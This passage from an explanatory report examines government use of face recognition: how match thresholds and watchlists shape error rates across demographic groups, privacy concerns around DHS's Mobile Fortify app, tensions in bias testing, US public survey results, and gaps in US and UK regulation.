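Suppose the agency raises the threshold and both rates fall tenfold. False alerts drop from 50 to 5 for group A and from 500 to 50 for group B. The ratio is the same, but 450 fewer people in group B face a false alert. The higher threshold also makes the software miss more targets. If 20 wanted people are in the crowd, it might spot 14 of them instead of 18.

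The agency could make the rates equal by setting a higher threshold for group B alone. But then the software would have to guess the race of everyone who walked past, and it would miss more of the wanted people in group B than in group A.

The watchlist can make the disparity worse. False matches occur mostly between people of the same group, so someone in group B is at greater risk when the list contains more B faces. Suppose, for simplicity, that all false matches are within a group and that the original list had 500 faces from each group. If the agency replaces it with a list of 200 A faces and 800 B faces, keeping the same software and threshold, A's false alerts fall from 50 to 20 and B's rise from 500 to about 800. B then has 40 times as many false alerts as A, up from 10 times. Even if the software had wrongly matched 0.1 percent of each group with the original list, the new list would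 produce 20 false alerts for A and 80 for B.

It is not obvious what a watchlist "that avoids bias" would look like. An agency can keep the list short, apply the same standard of seriousness to everyone on it, remove people it no longer needs to find and reject poor photos, but it can't leave out wanted people or add innocent ones to make the numbers even. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used poor photos in the watchlist of suspected shoplifters it ran from 2012 to 2020, and placed its face recognition system mainly in disproportionately non-white neighborhoods. Staff confronted customers over false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. US regulators later banned the company for five years from using face recognition in its stores.

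Choosing a threshold is often harder in practice than in the example. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's software, it wrongly matched 28 of them with mug shots, and a disproportionate number of those 28 were people of color. Amazon replied that the group had used the default threshold of 80 percent instead of the 99 percent recommended in the manual for police work, and that the mug shots might have been unbalanced. Both points were reasonable, but a police department could just as easily have used the default.

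Wilding and Boffey report that British police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent, forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until late 2025.

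The Home Office refuses to disclose the current threshold. It says the replacement algorithm it has bought has "no statistically significant bias", but that may not rule out different error rates for different groups. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the old software at a threshold of 0.85, it found a false positive rate of 1.2 percent for Black women and zero for white women, yet judged the differences between groups too small to be statistically significant.

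The fall from 56 to 14 percent doesn't show whether the chiefs were right to reverse the order. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8 percent of the correct matches. Police pictures are worse, so the higher setting may have made detectives miss many real suspects. But most of the lost "leads" may instead have been innocent people. The police could find out by taking a sample of closed cases in which they know the offender and rerunning the searches at both thresholds.

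## Privacy: who controls a face image after it is taken

Yeung and colleagues define privacy as a person's ability to control information about them. By this definition, when software searches millions of custody photos, the people in them lose privacy because they have no say in the search, even if the software always names the right suspect.

Control is different from secrecy. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness gives up some secrecy, but she keeps control as long as the doctor tells only the people she has agreed to. If a clerk could sell her file but has not, she has lost control even though the illness is still secret. Anonymity is different from both. A woman on a busy street is anonymous because few of the hundreds of people who see her face know her name. Face recognition can take away that anonymity by linking her face to her name, and through her name perhaps to her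 travel history or immigration status.

Nobody can control who sees or photographs their face in public, or change their face after a leak as they would a password. The definition of privacy would therefore be impossible to meet if "information about them" meant only the photograph. It makes more sense when applied to the steps that follow: whether someone turns the photo into a template, which gallery they search, what records they attach to the result, how long they keep it and who else receives it. A law can give people a say at each of these steps even when a stranger took the picture lawfully.

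The definition doesn't show which losses of control are justified, though some must be, since police can't let a fugitive decide who may look at his photo. It also doesn't cover someone who stays home from a protest because she fears that agents will scan the crowd, since nobody has collected information about her. The National Academies call terms like privacy contested and connect them to freedom from surveillance by the state or private companies, which covers her case better.

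### The immigration agents' app

Three of the RAND report's five red flags mainly concern privacy: unexpected or secondary use of personal information, capturing images without consent, and a lack of accessible redress. Mobile Fortify, a DHS phone app, raises all three. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use it to scan the faces of people they meet in the street. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which runs the border checkpoints, developed the app. It went into operation on May 20, 2025, according to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for that year.

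An ICE agent takes a photo with a phone app, which sends it to CBP for comparison with the images in its Traveler Verification Service. If there is no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints to search another DHS database. The results may include a name, date of birth, possible citizenship status and family relationships, according to an internal DHS privacy analysis described in Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. In a leaked email, ICE told officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The project also cites a WIRED report that ICE had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026.

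*Secondary use.* DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Traveler Verification Service* (2018) explains that CBP built the service to record arrivals and departures, a task Congress had given it. Travelers could expect border officers to compare their faces with photos on file, but they had little reason to think that an agent on a sidewalk would one day use the same service to identify them. The app can reportedly also pull records from other agencies, and a letter from Senator Markey's office (2025) lists the FBI's crime database as one source.

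*ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports on court records from Maine that show how ICE's data about a person can also reach CBP's border screening. *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents* (Fischler, 2026) covers a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that DHS used technology to identify people who were watching its agents, then retaliated, including by revoking their trusted-traveler benefits. The technology may not have been Mobile Fortify, but if the allegations are true, someone could lose access to faster airport screening for watching an arrest.

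To judge whether a use is "unexpected", an official should ask whether it would surprise the person in the photo. If she asks only whether her own department foresaw the use, she will rarely find this red flag. DHS, for example, expected to reuse its border data and put this in writing.

*Consent.* In the privacy analysis, DHS states that ICE "does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent". Agents also give no privacy notice when they take the picture. The same is true of nearly every police use of face recognition, but this app is unusual because agents can scan anyone they encounter, including US citizens. Where consent is unrealistic, a rule about how much suspicion an agent needs before taking the photo could provide some of the same protection.

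*Redress.* 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony that the app returned two different names for one detained woman, both wrong. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. The privacy group EPIC (2025) and 24 other organizations pointed out in a letter to DHS that CBP treats matches more cautiously at the border, where it checks a traveler's identity documents when there is a problem with a match.

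The department's inventory lists the app as deployed and "high-impact", but describes the appeal process, the impact assessment and the testing that should come before deployment as still "in-progress". An appeal would help only someone who knew about the match and its result. Every database that had received the wrong name would also have to be corrected, and the appeal might come too late for a person already in detention or on a plane. For this use, the most valuable redress is requiring agents to look at the passport a person is carrying before they act on a match.

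DHS also plans to give the technology to local police, according to a department document described in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). More than 1,000 state and local agencies could be eligible, so a wrongly matched person may not know which one to complain to.

### What an identification system can do without

RAND's summary recommends protecting data collected in public settings, using "anonymization or other means" to reduce how much of it is available, and restricting who can access it. Anonymization seems to defeat the purpose of many systems. If CBP removed the names from its gallery, an agent could learn that a man resembled someone in it, but not who that person was. Storing templates instead of photos doesn't make people anonymous either, since anyone with the same software could compare a template with a photo of a named person.

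But a system can identify people without keeping everything it collects. TSA's checkpoints delete a traveler's photo after a match, according to Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), and travelers can officially refuse the photo. People scanned with Mobile Fortify can't refuse, and CBP stores every photo and fingerprint from the app for fifteen years, even if the person is a US citizen or the search finds no match.

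That picture did not help the agent identify her, and deleting it the same day would not make the app worse at identifying the next person. CBP could also blur bystanders in the background. Storing the location is harder to justify than storing the face. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that the version for local police tags each photo with its location so that ICE can see where the encounter occurred. Over fifteen years, such tags could show where someone spends time. An agency that needs a record of where its officers made stops could keep it in the officers' logs, apart from the biometric data.

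When a photo did produce a match, DHS could keep the photo, the score and the matched image until the time for a challenge has run out, rather than delete them immediately. Someone the software mistook for another person needs these records to prove the mistake. DHS could also bar anyone from searching them for any purpose other than a challenge.

The Department of Homeland Security has had difficulty restricting access to face images. Customs and Border Protection failed to protect 184,000 images of travelers' faces before a breach in 2019, according to Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020). A subcontractor's employee had used an unencrypted USB drive to copy a set of them to the company's network, and at least 19 later appeared on the dark web.

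In September 2026 the department's inspector general published a summary of another audit, this time of TSA. Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID images* that a checkpoint vendor could extract images of travelers' passports and driver's licenses without the agency's knowledge. According to Cope and Ladun (2026), in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*, the audit found a "significant weakness" in the protection of passenger data, but the details are classified. The vendor may not have taken any images, but a promise to delete checkpoint photos protects travelers less if a contractor can copy their passport photos.

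### Testing for bias takes photographs too

If TSA deletes every photo after a match, it can't later check whether the software failed more often for Black travelers. Nextgov reports that the agency can switch its system to log data for testing. To measure bias with those logs, TSA would need the photos, proof of each traveler's identity, and a label for each person's race, sex and age. Together, these records would be more sensitive than the photos TSA had promised not to keep.

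The test would also require photos from a larger share of a small group than of a large one. Suppose the software fails to recognize 1 percent of travelers from one group and 2 percent from another. With 100 people from each, TSA could expect one failure in the first group and two in the second, a difference that might easily be chance. With 5,000 from each, it could expect 50 and 100, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If the first group has 50 million members and the second 100,000, getting 5,000 from each means photographing one in 10,000 people in the first and one in 20 in the second.

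Alice Xiang, an AI ethics researcher at Sony, examined this conflict in *Being "Seen" vs. "Mis-Seen"* (2022). Xiang argues that people left out of the training data ("unseen") don't escape surveillance, because police use the software on them anyway and it is then more likely to take them for somebody else ("mis-seen"). The remedies she discusses include data collection by a trusted third party, techniques that let developers use images without exposing them, artificial faces, informed consent and government audits. She also considers a right not to be disproportionately mis-seen.

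Informed consent seems the most promising of these for testing. The National Physical Laboratory used volunteers to test the British police software, although it had too few Black women for a precise result. An agency could pay several thousand people, tell them what it will do with their photos and delete the photos afterwards. Consent works less well for training, which can require millions of faces. Artificial faces are also imperfect, since the program that makes them has usually learned from real ones and may copy the gaps in its training data.

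DHS has shown that it can do some of this testing. In January 2025 it published performance reviews of eight of its main uses of face recognition and compared demographic groups where possible, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. ICE, however, stated in the department's inventory that it did not train, test or evaluate the models used in Mobile Fortify, and referred readers to CBP.

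Xiang is right about wrongful matches, but a correct match can also harm the person it identifies. If ICE's app became better at recognizing Latino faces, agents would detain fewer Latino citizens by mistake, but they could also identify more Latino protesters by name. A Latino person may reasonably refuse to supply a photo to improve the app, though they might gladly supply one to improve face recognition at airport gates. An agency that asks people for photos to make face recognition fairer should therefore first say which systems will use them.

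### What Americans thought of the uses

After the 2020 report, Yeung helped RAND survey US adults about government use of face recognition. Seventy-five percent saw risks and 66 percent saw benefits. Half thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and about 40 percent gave neutral or unclear answers, so only about one in ten disagreed.

Their support depended heavily on the purpose:

| Use of face recognition | Support | Oppose |
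|---|---|---|
| Identify a crime suspect | 79% | 6% |
| Identify airport travelers | 53% | 17% |
| Identify someone suspected of an immigration violation | 42% | 30% |
| Identify people at protests | 33% | 39% |
| Identify people in public spaces such as parks | 33% | 38% |

Mobile Fortify combines the third use with the last one, and perhaps sometimes the fourth. The survey asked about each use separately, so it can't show how many people would support scanning strangers in the street to check their immigration status. It also came too early to ask about the app.

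It is not quite clear how early the survey took place. In the San Francisco Chronicle's *Americans Need to Know How the Government Will Use AI* (2024), Yeung and Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND policy researcher, date it to 2021. But they also recall waiting 15 months for approval, and write that large language models had "burst onto the scene" by the time it came, which most people would place in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. RAND's researchers wrote the questions in 2020, so a 15-month wait would have ended between spring 2021 and spring 2022. The 2021 date is therefore probably right, and the remark about language models slightly imprecise.

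Sixty-six percent of respondents rated it important for the government to get consent before collecting images of people's faces. More rated it important for the government to get consent before sharing the images (78 percent), destroy images it no longer needs (79 percent) and store images securely (86 percent). Respondents therefore seem to have cared at least as much about what happens to an image later as about its collection. The figures combine "very" and "somewhat" important, so they don't show how strongly people felt about each safeguard.

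Yeung and Boudreaux concluded that Americans cared more about how the government used a technology than about which one it used. The survey supports this fairly well. Answers were similar for face recognition, license plate readers and the other technologies, while support for face recognition ranged from 82 percent for identifying a crime victim to 23 percent for predicting who might commit a crime. But many respondents had no strong opinion, and some may not have considered how the technologies differ, such as the fact that people can avoid a plate reader by leaving the car at home but can't avoid face recognition that way.

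Based on these results, RAND advised DHS to take greater care over the uses that people opposed. It also saw an important role for the department in "proactively shaping public perceptions". Only 29 percent of respondents trusted DHS's use of face recognition. If people distrust it because of how agents might use it, changing that use would be better than trying to shape their perceptions.

### Rules without a common law

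Yeung and colleagues found that no unified set of rules governed face recognition, and that the patchwork of laws limited efforts to address privacy and bias. The United States still has no general federal law on face recognition. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described privacy, disclosure, bias and accuracy as issues for policymakers to consider. Lawmakers also have little to weigh against these concerns, because nobody has yet measured the benefits of police use, according to Peterson and colleagues.

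The protection a person gets depends on who takes the image. A 2008 Illinois law requires private companies to get written consent before they scan a customer's face, but it doesn't bind ICE agents. Their department has to follow the federal Privacy Act of 1974, which requires public notice of certain government records and mainly protects citizens and permanent residents. A visitor on a tourist visa may therefore have a stronger claim against a shop that scans their face than against the government.

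DHS did have something close to unified rules of its own in Directive 026-11, from September 2023, which prohibited officers from using an identification match as the "sole basis" for enforcement action. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED reported that the department removed its department-wide limits on face recognition before it approved Mobile Fortify. EPIC and the other groups asked DHS in November 2025 whether the directive still applied. A department can withdraw its own directive, and the protection it gives people, without a vote in Congress.

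The missing assessment for Mobile Fortify has less to do with a patchwork of laws than with agencies judging their own compliance with a rule that was clear enough. The privacy officers of CBP and ICE found that the app required a full privacy impact assessment, but then decided that existing paperwork was sufficient. ICE pointed to an assessment from 2019. EPIC objects that the 2019 assessment covers people who were already subjects of an investigation or removal case, whereas agents may use the app on anyone they meet. Biometric Update adds that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which might have challenged the agencies, has been largely out of action during President Trump's second term.

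The United Kingdom took a different course in November 2026, with a plan for a single framework. This could spare police forces and the public from piecing together their duties and rights from several laws. The rules would not necessarily be strict, since a single law could allow every agency to keep unmatched photos for fifteen years. To prevent what happened with Mobile Fortify, a statute would have to specify which uses are allowed and when agencies must delete photos, and empower someone outside the agency to stop a system that has not passed its assessment.
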